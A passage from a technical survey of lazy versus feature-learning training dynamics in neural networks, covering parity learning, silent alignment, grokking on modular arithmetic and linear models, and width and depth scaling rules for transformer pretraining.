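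For the earlier target, 2x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, a network in the feature-learning regime can therefore get stuck at the same loss as a lazy one. Its hidden units turn toward x₁, but in this training regime its error never falls below 20 percent of the variance. So a stall in the loss doesn't show which regime a network is in.

Networks can still learn such targets, but more slowly. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a target's leap as the largest number of new inputs that any one of its terms adds, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that training time grows as d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs, and they prove a version of this for certain targets and a modified training procedure. The target 2x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of two, and the target x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of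 three. With 100 inputs, the conjecture gives training times on the order of 10,000 for the first and one million for the second.

Fixed kernels also learn low-degree terms first, but learning x₁x₂ does not make x₁x₂x₃ any easier for them to learn. In a network whose features change, learning x₁x₂ creates the gradient for the next term, x₁x₂x₃. Researchers have also used staircase functions to test feature measures, with shuffled labels as a control.

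### Parities: features that form while the loss is flat

A parity is the product of k out of n random signs, with no lower-degree terms to make it easier to learn. It is +1 if an even number of the relevant inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. If a guess at the relevant inputs gets all but one right, the product of the guessed inputs is still uncorrelated with the parity, just as it would be if the guess were completely wrong, so partial success barely lowers the loss.

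In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on this task with 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which two, three or four were relevant. Their 15 main architectures included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with a sine-shaped response. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of starting weights and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024 examples. Every batch was new, so the networks could not memorize a training set.

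For every combination of settings, at least 5 of 25 random starts reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tested. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16. In almost all the architectures, the error stayed near that of random guessing for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but in wide networks with polynomial units it declined from the start.

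Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that the networks did not find the answer by random search. In a million runs, none succeeded much earlier than usual, whereas some random searches would have. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw. Widening the network also sped up training less than it would have if the network were running many random searches in parallel.

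The alternative is steady progress that does not show up in the loss. A single ReLU unit with all its weights equal to one shows where this progress comes from, through its average gradient on a parity of k inputs. For a relevant input, the gradient measures how the unit's on-off state correlates with the product of the other k−1 relevant inputs. For an irrelevant input, the product has k+1 inputs, and the correlation is weaker. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

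| Parity of 101 inputs | Gradient on a relevant weight | Gradient on an irrelevant weight | Examples needed to see the larger one above the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relevant inputs | 0.04 | 0.0004 | a few hundred |
| Four relevant inputs | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | about three million |

The starting gradient thus points to the relevant inputs, but with four of them, averaging out the noise takes millions of examples. Training on small batches can average it out gradually over many small steps. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start, ‖wₜ − w₀‖_∞, rose throughout the plateau. This measure behaved differently when they trained on pure noise. Their convergence proof for ordinary two-layer networks needs very large batches, so it does not cover the small-batch runs.

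They also solved the training dynamics of an idealized network that multiplies k sums. Each sum is over its own group of inputs, only one of which is relevant. If all the weights start at one and k = 3, the relevant weights follow dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t), while the others stay at one on average. With 10,000 inputs in each group, a relevant weight must reach about 100 before it stands out from the combined effect of the rest.

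| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.00% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.00% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.03% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 100% |

The relevant weights grow tenfold before accuracy rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Barak and colleagues proved that, for three or more relevant inputs, the share of training time spent at 49 percent error or higher approaches one as the groups grow.

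The small networks' eventual success is evidence of feature learning. A two-layer network with 30 inputs and 10 hidden units has a little over 300 weights, but there are 27,405 parities of four inputs. Barak and colleagues show that no fixed kernel with so few features can fit all of these parities unless its weights become very large. When they reused a small training set, some networks fitted the examples long before generalizing, a delay that also occurs in polynomial regression.

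### Silent alignment: the kernel turns before the loss moves

On much easier targets, features can also form before the loss falls. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones. They first whitened the images so that the data varied equally in every direction. The kernel-task alignment rose early and settled by about t = 50, but the loss and the kernel's overall size did not begin to change until about t = 300. They call this effect silent alignment.

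It requires small starting weights, and a two-layer linear network, f(x) = aᵀWx, shows why. Let the target be sβ · x, where β is a direction of length one and s sets the target's strength. The tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = xᵀWᵀWx′ + ‖a‖² x · x′

While the output is still close to zero, whitened data give

da/dt ≈ sWβ and dW/dt ≈ s aβᵀ

The output weights and the part of W along β therefore make each other grow, both in proportion to e^(st), while the rest of W stays at its starting size. After a time of about 1/s, the kernel is nearly proportional to xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′, where I is the identity matrix, so it is twice as strong along the target direction as along any direction perpendicular to it. This time does not depend on the size of the starting weights.

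The output, however, is the product of two small layers. If the initial weights have size ε, the output starts at around ε² and takes time proportional to log(s/ε²)/s to become noticeable. The table shows a wide network with s = 1, ε = 0.001 and as many hidden units as inputs.

| Time | Kernel strength along β, relative to other directions | Output, as a share of the target | Loss, relative to its starting value |
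|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.02% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1% | 98% |
| 7 | 2.0 | 38% | 39% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 97% | 0.1% |

By the time the loss falls, the kernel has stopped changing direction and only grows in size. Centered alignment ignores size, so using it to compare the kernels at t = 5 and t = 9 would show almost no change, and an experimenter might conclude that the network was lazy. Comparing either kernel with the one at t = 0 would show the change in direction.

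This also means a network in the feature-learning regime can end up as a kernel method. Atanasov and colleagues found that kernel regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the trained network's predictions on test images, while regression with the initial kernel did not. They saw similar behavior on whitened CIFAR-10 images, including in a residual network.

Ordinary images are not whitened, and this weakens the effect. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the linear network's kernel first turns toward a mixture of β and the directions of high variance, then turns again while the loss is falling. In experiments with partly whitened photographs, the closer the data were to fully whitened, the better the final kernel predicted the network's output. Even without whitening, the final kernel predicted the output much better than the starting kernel did.

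Depth also narrows the gap in time between alignment and the fall in loss. In linear networks with three or more layers, as the starting weights shrink, the times to reach both events grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them no longer increases. Alignment still came first in the experiments.

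## Delayed generalization on modular arithmetic and polynomial regression

A network can fit all its training data and only much later do well on new data. This delay, called grokking, became widely known in 2022, when Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic tables. One task was modular addition, which gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime number p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. There are p² possible pairs of a and b, and the network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent while test accuracy stayed near chance. Much later, test accuracy also rose to almost 100 percent.

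Some networks first memorize the sums and later learn the rule, and in these networks a late fall in test loss is a sign of feature learning. But the same delay also occurs in models whose features cannot change.

### From the starting kernel to new features

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that grokking happens when a network starts out lazy and learns features late. The network first fits the training data with its initial kernel, which is poorly suited to the task, so the test loss stays high or even rises. The test loss falls only after the features change.

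Their main example is a two-layer network with all its output weights fixed at one:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The inputs x have D independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1/D. The target is y = ½(β · x)², which is quadratic in the input's projection onto a single direction β. As before, α is the output scale, and ε controls how strongly each hidden unit responds to quadratic patterns. Kumar and colleagues trained the network by plain gradient descent on a fixed set of P examples.

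Since φ is quadratic, the output depends on only two averages over the hidden units, w̄ (the mean of wᵢ) and M (the mean of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ):

f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx

To match the target, the network needs w̄ = 0 and αεM = ββᵀ, which means that its quadratic part must point along β. In a wide network, w̄ starts at zero and M at the identity matrix, with no preferred direction. The starting kernel is then

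K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)²

Linear functions have eigenvalue 1/D under this kernel, and quadratic functions such as x₁x₂ have eigenvalue 2ε²/D². The paper's main text has 2ε/D², but the derivation in its appendix gives ε². With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the kernel learns linear functions 200 times as fast as quadratic ones, although the target has no linear part. A fixed kernel would need about D²/(2ε²), or 20,000, examples to learn the target, whereas a network that learns features needs closer to D. With a training set between these two sizes, the network can generalize only if its features change.

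The test loss splits exactly into three parts:

L = ¼(|β|²/D − αε Tr M/D)² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D

Here Tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The first part measures whether the quadratic output has the right overall size, the second whether it points in the right direction, and the third how much of the output is linear. The table lists their values for a few possible states of the network, with D = 100 and |β|² = 100.

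| State of the network | Size error | Direction error | Linear error | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is zero | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right size, no preferred direction | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a spurious linear part | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Aligned with β | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the poorly aligned example of kernel regression, the network first fits chance correlations in the sample with its strongest modes, which here are linear. In Kumar and colleagues' run, the linear part grew early and produced a peak in the test loss. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, M began to turn toward β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell. This late fall does come from feature learning, since M records the directions of the network's hidden units.

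### What lengthens or removes the delay

If this account is right, the delay should depend on how lazy the network is and how badly its starting kernel fits the task. Kumar and colleagues varied both. Raising α, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. In the limit of very large α, the features never changed and the final test loss stayed high.

Lowering ε weakens the kernel's quadratic modes, which reduces kernel-task alignment. This also lengthened the delay, but the final test loss was lower. As on the hard power-law tasks, the network needs large weights to fit a target that lies in weak modes. The weights move so far that the linear approximation no longer holds, and the network ends up with better features than one that started with an adequate kernel.

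Grokking also depends on the number of examples. With 50 examples, the network never generalized. With 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking without changing α, by changing the answers the network had to learn. They computed the starting kernel on random Gaussian inputs and used one of its eigenvectors as the answers. The network generalized at once with the strongest eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and failed to generalize with the 100th. With more data, networks also generalized on harder eigenvectors.

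They then checked the account on three tasks from earlier work on grokking:

- On addition modulo 23, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units trained on 90 percent of the sums. It grokked under plain gradient descent, and changing α lengthened or removed the delay.
- On MNIST, Ziming Liu and colleagues had induced grokking by enlarging the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by lowering α, without touching the weights.
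- On modular addition with a one-layer transformer, lowering α to 0.15 almost eliminated the delay.

The transformer was trained with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks every weight. With α = 0.5, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back. This fits the idea that weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime while a large α keeps it there.

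However, the transformer still grokked even though its loss departed from that of its linearized version early in training. Its delay therefore cannot be just a long lazy phase followed by feature learning. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

### Grokking in a linear model

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports grokking in a model with no hidden layer. A linear "student" learns to copy a linear "teacher" from examples with Gaussian inputs. The features are the input coordinates, so training cannot change them.

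Let δ be the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. The test loss is ‖δ‖², and the training loss is δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. As in the fixed-feature model, each component of the error shrinks at its own speed, here set by an eigenvalue ν of Σ. Averaged over the eigenvalues, with learning rate η and up to a common factor, the losses after t steps are approximately

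training loss = mean of ν exp(−4ηνt) and test loss = mean of exp(−4ηνt)

The extra factor ν causes the delay. In a small sample, the inputs happen to vary little in some directions. Errors in those directions hardly affect the training loss and take a long time to correct, but they count fully toward the test loss.

The size of the effect depends on r, the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. If r is below one, the smallest eigenvalue is about (1 − √r)², and the delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy is about

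ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

For a learning rate of 0.01, the formulas give these values:

| Inputs per training example (r) | Test loss divided by training loss, late in training | Delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 720 |
| 0.9 | 380 | 56,000 |

To speak of accuracy in a regression task, Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold. Accuracy is then a fixed function of the loss:

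| Loss, as a multiple of the threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

When the loss falls exponentially, it takes the same time to get from each row to the next. Accuracy barely moves at first and then jumps from 25 to almost 100 percent, although the loss keeps falling at the same exponential rate as it crosses the threshold. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump is an artifact of the accuracy measure and need not mark a change from "memorization" to "understanding".

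Kumar and colleagues agree that accuracy can be a misleading measure of grokking. In one of their own examples, a single training run appeared to grok under some accuracy thresholds but not others, even though its training and test losses fell together throughout. They therefore define grokking by loss, requiring the test loss to hold steady or rise while the training loss falls.

### A late fall in the loss itself

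Even the test loss can fall late when the features are fixed. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved this in *To Grok Grokking* for a linear model trained with weight decay on any fixed set of features. The model has more features than training examples, so its weights split into a part that affects the training predictions and a part that does not.

Gradient descent quickly corrects the part that affects the training predictions. The other part starts at random values, and only weight decay changes it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the strength of the decay. Until it has faded, it adds random errors to predictions on new inputs. This error halves about every 0.35/(ηλ) steps, or 35,000 steps for η = 1 and λ = 0.00001. Plots of grokking usually have a logarithmic time axis, which makes this smooth decay look abrupt, like that of the slow mode in the circle example.

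Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough examples and features, the model fits its training data early, keeps a high test loss for a time proportional to 1/λ, and eventually reaches a test loss as low as desired. They saw the same pattern when they trained only the output weights of a network with 10,000 random hidden units to match a single ReLU unit.

The late improvement in these models comes from removing the random starting weights. A model whose trainable weights all started at zero would not improve in this way. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in other linear models and in Gaussian processes, a standard kernel-based method, so it is not unique to neural networks. Attributing a late fall in test loss to new features requires either measuring the features or explaining why the old ones could not have produced the fall.

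### Why the starting kernel fails on modular addition

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives such a reason for modular addition. The network has a separate input for each number, so its random starting weights don't encode the fact that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Relabeling the numbers at random would not change how hard training is on average. The starting kernel is therefore no better suited to the true addition table than to any of its scrambled versions. As with the products of inputs in the previous section, a kernel method with limited data cannot learn all of these targets.

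Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a kernel method with this symmetry needs a constant fraction of all p² sums. With fewer, its expected squared error is at least half that of always answering zero. For a version of the task where the network judges whether a proposed sum is correct, they also proved that the starting kernel of a moderately wide network can fit the training data exactly. Together, these results explain how a lazy network can memorize its training sums and still fail on the others.

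Networks outside the lazy regime can generalize from fewer sums than the kernel needs. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a two-layer network generalizes from about p^(5/3) sums, up to logarithmic factors, if it gets every training sum right by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. Ignoring constants, that is 22 percent of the table for p = 97 and 10 percent for p = 997. The share that the network needs shrinks as the table grows, whereas the kernel's share cannot fall toward zero.

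In these experiments, the tangent kernel changed very little until the network had fitted its training data, then changed far more. Smaller starting weights made the network leave the lazy regime earlier, which closed the gap between the training and test curves but slowed learning.

For large tables, a low squared error after training on a small share of the sums is therefore good evidence that the features have changed. The theorem does not give the constant fraction, so it cannot show whether the features changed in a network trained on, say, half of a small table. It also covers only squared error. A kernel could have a large squared error and still give the correct sum its highest score, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether their bound extends to classification error. They also did not prove that gradient descent finds the good solutions, though it did in their experiments.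 Xu and colleagues reviewed this literature and found no complete proof that a network groks by moving from the lazy to the feature-learning regime.

### Features that improve before the test loss does

In a neural network, features and output weights usually change together. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, separated them with an algorithm called a recursive feature machine. It repeats three steps:

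1. Fit the training data exactly with a kernel method.
2. Measure which input directions most affect the fitted function, by averaging the outer products of its gradients with respect to the input.
3. Rescale the inputs to strengthen those directions, and start again.

The training loss is zero at every round, so it cannot be used to measure progress. On arithmetic modulo 61, the test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss barely changed for about eight rounds. The test loss then began to fall, and a few rounds later the accuracy rose sharply to 100 percent.

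Mallinar and colleagues found that the features had been improving all along. The matrix that rescales the inputs gradually developed striped blocks in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place. In such a block, called circulant, the entry for a pair of numbers depends only on their difference modulo p or, in a mirrored version, on their sum modulo p. The matrix moved closer to this pattern almost steadily over the first ten rounds. The method seemed to be learning the cyclic order of the numbers before it could use it. Two-layer networks developed the same pattern, and for 5 to 10 passes through the data their features improved while the test loss did not.

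This hidden progress resembles that in parity learning, but it is easier to interpret. Each round refits the output weights from scratch, so the change in test accuracy can only come from the features. To measure the progress, however, an experimenter must either know the right pattern in advance or compare each round's features with those of the finished model.

Mallinar and colleagues also built the pattern into a standard kernel method from the start by transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix. They then trained the kernel with its features fixed. It generalized and did better than the recursive machine that had to learn the pattern. Fixed features can therefore solve modular addition if they already encode the cyclic order. This is consistent with the bound from Mohamadi and colleagues, which covers only kernels that treat all orderings of the numbers alike.

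Neural networks also benefited from the transformation. When trained on 17.5 percent of the table, networks given transformed inputs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred passes, with little delay, while networks given the original inputs did not reach it within 3,000.

### Does grokking in regression need weight decay?

Early explanations of grokking relied on weight decay. Liu and colleagues, and later Vikrant Varma and colleagues, argued that a network first finds a memorizing solution with large weights, and that weight decay then slowly moves it to a generalizing one with smaller weights. Kumar and colleagues give two counterexamples. They trained networks on their quadratic target and on addition modulo 23, using squared loss and no weight decay, and in both cases the overall size of the weights grew as the network generalized.

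Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, put the older explanation on a firmer footing. They studied training by gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, with weak weight decay:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

where F is the training loss. They proved, under some smoothness conditions, that training has two phases when λ is small. The weights first move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach a set of solutions that all fit the data. After a time of about 1/λ, they begin to drift along this set toward solutions with smaller weights.

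Boursier and colleagues acknowledge reports of grokking without weight decay, citing Kumar and colleagues, but write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking "cannot occur in regression tasks unless weight decay is used". The argument is that when the squared loss on the training data is exactly zero, its gradient is zero too, so without weight decay the weights stop moving and the test loss can no longer change. Classification networks usually train with a loss that never quite reaches zero, so their weights can keep moving. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a solvable classification model that groks without weight decay.

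The disagreement is mostly about how complete the first phase must be. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, the training loss was low but not zero when the features began to change. On modular addition, the network classified every training sum correctly after about 2,000 passes, when its training loss was about 0.06. That loss kept falling, so there was still a gradient to change the features, and the test loss dropped below 0.06 about 1,000 to 2,000 passes later. Levi and colleagues' linear model also shows a delay in regression without weight decay, for the same reason.

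Regression does not need weight decay to grok, if grokking means generalizing long after the training loss has become small. But if the training loss must first reach zero, the gradient of a squared loss vanishes at that point, and gradient descent needs weight decay or some other force to keep changing the weights. Weight decay also makes very long delays easy to produce, since halving its coefficient λ doubles the delay.

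Weights can shrink without the features changing. In linear regression, the drift described by Boursier and colleagues changes only the weights on fixed features, but in a model with several layers it can change the features too. They illustrate this with a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three, meaning that it can be built from three patterns. They trained the model, a product of two smaller matrices, on half the entries. It fitted them almost at once using many patterns, but the test loss stayed high. Much later, all but three of the patterns faded, and the model recovered the missing entries.

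The time to generalize does not distinguish these cases either. Kumar and colleagues cite a proof that the tangent kernel changes at a rate proportional to the weight decay λ, and use it to argue that the time to generalize should scale as 1/λ. Xu and colleagues derive the same scaling for features that never change.

### Solutions that fit equally well

When many solutions fit the training data, singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, uses the local learning coefficient to measure how much the weights can vary near each one without raising the loss much. The coefficient is defined by how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with loss within a small amount s of the minimum shrinks as s decreases. This volume shrinks roughly as s to the power of the coefficient. In a model with two weights that both affect the loss, those settings form a small disc and the coefficient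 is 1. If only one weight affects the loss, they form a strip and the coefficient is ½.

In singular learning theory, a solution's Bayesian free energy is approximately nL + c ln n, where n is the number of examples, L the average training loss and c the learning coefficient. If two solutions fit equally well, Bayesian learning increasingly favors the one with the lower coefficient as n grows. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose that grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with a high coefficient to a generalizing one with a low coefficient. They note that the theory ranks the solutions but does not predict when gradient descent will move between them.

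Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for two-layer networks with K quadratic hidden units trained on addition modulo p. For a memorizing solution with frozen hidden weights, the coefficient lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For a typical feature-learning solution, it is K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the coefficient is about 2,800 to 27,000 for memorization and about 81,000 for feature learning. Memorization therefore has the lower coefficient, the opposite of the proposed order. However, the formulas are not directly comparable, because the one for memorization counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may behave as if it had fewer distinct hidden units, which would lower its coefficient.

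The support for their proposal therefore comes from measurements. In 100 runs at these settings, the coefficient, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak after the network had fitted its training sums, then fell as test accuracy climbed. The loss curvature followed a similar path at first but rose again once the network had generalized, while the coefficient kept falling until it levelled off.

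If the estimates are accurate, a linearized network could not produce this pattern. Its coefficient is half the number of independent directions among its features, according to another of Cullen and colleagues' formulas. That number stays the same while the features are fixed, whatever weights the network gives them.

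## Pretraining deep transformers: a falling loss with layers that stay close to linear

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token's representation through a stack of layers.

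Whether pretraining is lazy depends on both the model's size and how developers scale the starting weights, the learning rate and the layers' outputs as they make the model wider or deeper.

### Scaling a network's width

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out which scalings let features change in very wide networks. One example is a two-layer network whose output is the sum of vᵢσ(wᵢ · x) over N hidden units. In the standard scaling, each output weight vᵢ starts at a size of about 1/√N.

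One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes each output weight by about η. These changes add up over the N units and shift the output by about ηN, so training becomes unstable if η is much larger than 1/N. But the gradient on a hidden unit is proportional to its output weight, so with η at about 1/N the unit moves by only about N^(−3/2), or about one millionth at a width of 10,000.

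Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal update parametrization, starts the output weights smaller and gives each layer its own learning rate.

| Quantity | Standard scaling | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size of the output weights | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Learning rate of the output weights | 1/N | 1/N |
| Learning rate of the hidden weights | 1/N | N |
| Change in the output per step | about 1 | about 1 |
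| Change in each hidden unit per step | N^(−3/2) | about 1 |

The output changes equally fast in both columns, so the loss can fall in both, but the hidden units change only in the second. For two-layer networks, the second column's scaling is equivalent to the 1/N scaling from the first section. Yang and Hu extended it to deeper networks and proved, for a broad family of scalings, that if training neither diverges nor stalls as the width goes to infinity, then either the last hidden layer changes or the network follows kernel gradient descent, but not both.

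In the infinite-width limit, the standard scaling gives kernel behavior. So does the scaling used in the earlier estimate of the width at which small dense networks lose feature learning. Yang and Hu stress that the division between kernel behavior and feature learning applies only in the limit, and that ordinary finite-width networks do learn features under the standard scaling.

The maximal update scaling also saves computation. If a wide model trains the same way as a narrow one, developers can find the best learning rate on the narrow model and reuse it. But the theory may describe only part of a long run. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kosson and colleagues, which found that the theory's assumptions about how updates line up with activations hold only briefly at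 the start of large-scale training. For most of the run, weight decay kept the changes in features similar across widths.

### Word analogies with fixed features

Yang and Hu tested the two limits on Word2Vec, an early form of language pretraining. A network with one hidden layer learns to predict a missing word from the words around it, and its hidden activations then serve as word representations. They evaluated these representations on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". To find it, they subtracted the representation of "woman" from that of "man", added that of "queen" and picked the word that best matched the result.

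| Network | Accuracy, smaller Wikipedia sample | Accuracy, larger Wikipedia sample |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | 0% | 0% |
| Width 256, maximal update | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| Width 1,024, maximal update | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| Infinite width, maximal update | 43.31% | 56.45% |

Yang and Hu derived the kernel limit's score from theory. Word representations remain random in that limit, so each answer is a random choice among 71,291 words in the smaller sample and 142,276 in the larger. St-Arnaud and colleagues criticized this experiment for using a single hidden layer.

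The kernel limit can still learn despite its score of zero on the analogy test. Because the network has no nonlinearity, its kernel limit is a linear model with a separate adjustable number for every pair of context word and predicted word. Such a model can learn that "crown" makes "queen" more likely, which lowers its prediction loss. Training changes its predictions but not the hidden representations that the analogy test uses.

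On another task, Yang and Hu trained networks to recognize five unfamiliar handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. The kernel limit of a linear network reached 41.7 percent accuracy, above the 20 percent expected from guessing. A feature-learning version with only eight hidden units reached 64.5 percent.

### Adding up the blocks of a deep transformer

Depth raises a separate problem, because a transformer's layers add to a running total. Each layer contains two blocks. One, called attention, combines information from different tokens, and the other is a small fully connected network. Every block reads the current representation h and adds its own output to it. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied models in which a power of the depth L multiplies each block's output:

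h_new = h + L^(−a) F(h)

F is the block, and the exponent a is unrelated to the output scale α. With a = 0 there is no depth scaling.

Before training, the blocks' outputs are random and partly cancel. The sum of L such outputs has a size of about √L · L^(−a), which stays bounded only if a is at least 0.5. During training, the changes in different blocks point in similar directions and add up without canceling. If each weight changes by Δw, the representation changes by about L · L^(−a) · Δw. Keeping this total at order one requires

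Δw ≈ L^(a−1)

With a = 1, the weights in each block change by the same amount whatever the model's depth L, but with a = 0.5 the change shrinks in proportion to 1/√L as the model gets deeper.

### Why the blocks become nearly linear

Dey and colleagues show the consequence in a block made of two numbers, F(h) = w₂w₁h. When both weights change, the block's contribution changes by

L^(−a) h (w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂) + L^(−a) h Δw₁Δw₂

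The block's linearization predicts the first term, which is of order L^(−a) · L^(a−1) = 1/L for every a. The second term, which the linearization leaves out, is of order L^(a−2). Dividing the second by the first gives L^(a−1), which is constant for a = 1 but shrinks as 1/√L for a = 0.5.

Suppose that both weights start at one and that training changes them by 0.2 in a two-layer model.

| Layers | Change in each weight, a = 0.5 | Nonlinear part relative to linear part, a = 0.5 | The same, a = 1 |
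|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.05 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 126 | 0.025 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.3% | 10% |

The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers. At that depth, the nonlinear part would be about an eighth of its share in the two-layer model. In blocks with more matrices, terms with three or more weight changes shrink even faster when a = 0.5.

Dey and colleagues call a layer lazy with respect to some weights if its response to a change in those weights approaches its linearization as width and depth grow. They named the scaling with a = 1 CompleteP because 1 is the only exponent from 0.5 to 1 for which no layer becomes lazy with respect to any of the weights before it.

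This kind of laziness is much weaker than that of a fixed tangent kernel. With a = 0.5, each block's contribution changes by only about 1/L, but the changes across all L blocks add up to a change of order one in the representation. In the toy model, if training makes each block increase h by a further fraction 1/L, the final representation grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L)^L, or about 2.7 in a deep model. Linearizing in all the weights at once would predict a factor of 2. So the whole network is not close to its linearization, even though each block is nearly linear in its own weights.

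### Loss under each depth scaling

Dey and colleagues trained transformers on SlimPajama, a mixture of web text, academic writing and code. In one set of runs, they held the width at 256, varied the depth from 2 to 128 layers, and trained every model on 300 million tokens. With a = 1, the best learning rate was the same at all depths. With a = 0.5 or no depth scaling, it changed with depth, and deeper models that reused the best learning rate for two layers did not consistently improve on shallower ones.

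They also trained models with 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters (weights) on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. Within each size class, they varied the shape from shallow and wide to deep and narrow. For the largest class, the test losses at the best shape and the deepest shape were:

| Scaling | Loss, 32 layers | Loss, 179 layers | Average task accuracy, 32 layers | Average task accuracy, 179 layers |
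|---|---|---|---|---|
| No depth scaling | 2.302 | 2.386 | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| a = 0.5 | 2.326 | 2.417 | 54.3% | 50.1% |
| a = 1 | 2.286 | 2.330 | 55.2% | 54.3% |

The loss fell a long way under every scaling. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8, and all six models reached losses 77 to 79 percent lower. Someone who saw only one of these loss curves would have no reason to suspect that the model's blocks were close to linear.

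The differences in loss between scalings correspond to large savings in computation, because the loss falls slowly as computation increases. At 32 layers, the loss with a = 1 was 0.016, or 0.7 percent, lower than with no depth scaling, which Dey and colleagues equate to saving 11.8 percent of the computation. At 179 layers, it was 0.056 lower than with no depth scaling, equivalent to a saving of 34.4 percent. The gaps between a = 0.5 and a = 1 were larger, at 0.040 for 32 layers and 0.087 for 179 layers.

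More training did not remove the advantage of a = 1. When trained on 200 tokens per parameter, two smaller model sizes had their lowest loss with a = 1 at both the best and the deepest shape. At 125 layers, for example, the loss was 2.497 with a = 1 and 2.534 with a = 0.5.

### Is laziness the cause of the higher loss?

These experiments changed more than how linear the blocks were. The shape comparison used a learning rate chosen for two layers, which suited a = 1 at every depth but not a = 0.5. In the runs on 300 million tokens, deeper models with a = 0.5 did better than shallower ones when the learning rate was four times as high. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poorly tuned learning rate. Tuning probably explains less of the gap at 20 tokens per parameter, where Dey and colleagues found the loss much less sensitive to the learning rate.

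Laziness alone also doesn't explain how the scalings rank. At the largest size, models with no depth scaling beat those with a = 0.5 in both shapes, although the theory predicts that models without depth scaling become unstable as depth increases. Dey and colleagues present their argument about laziness as one possible intuition for why a = 1 works well. Their derivation also assumes a fixed number of training tokens, while in practice larger models train on more.

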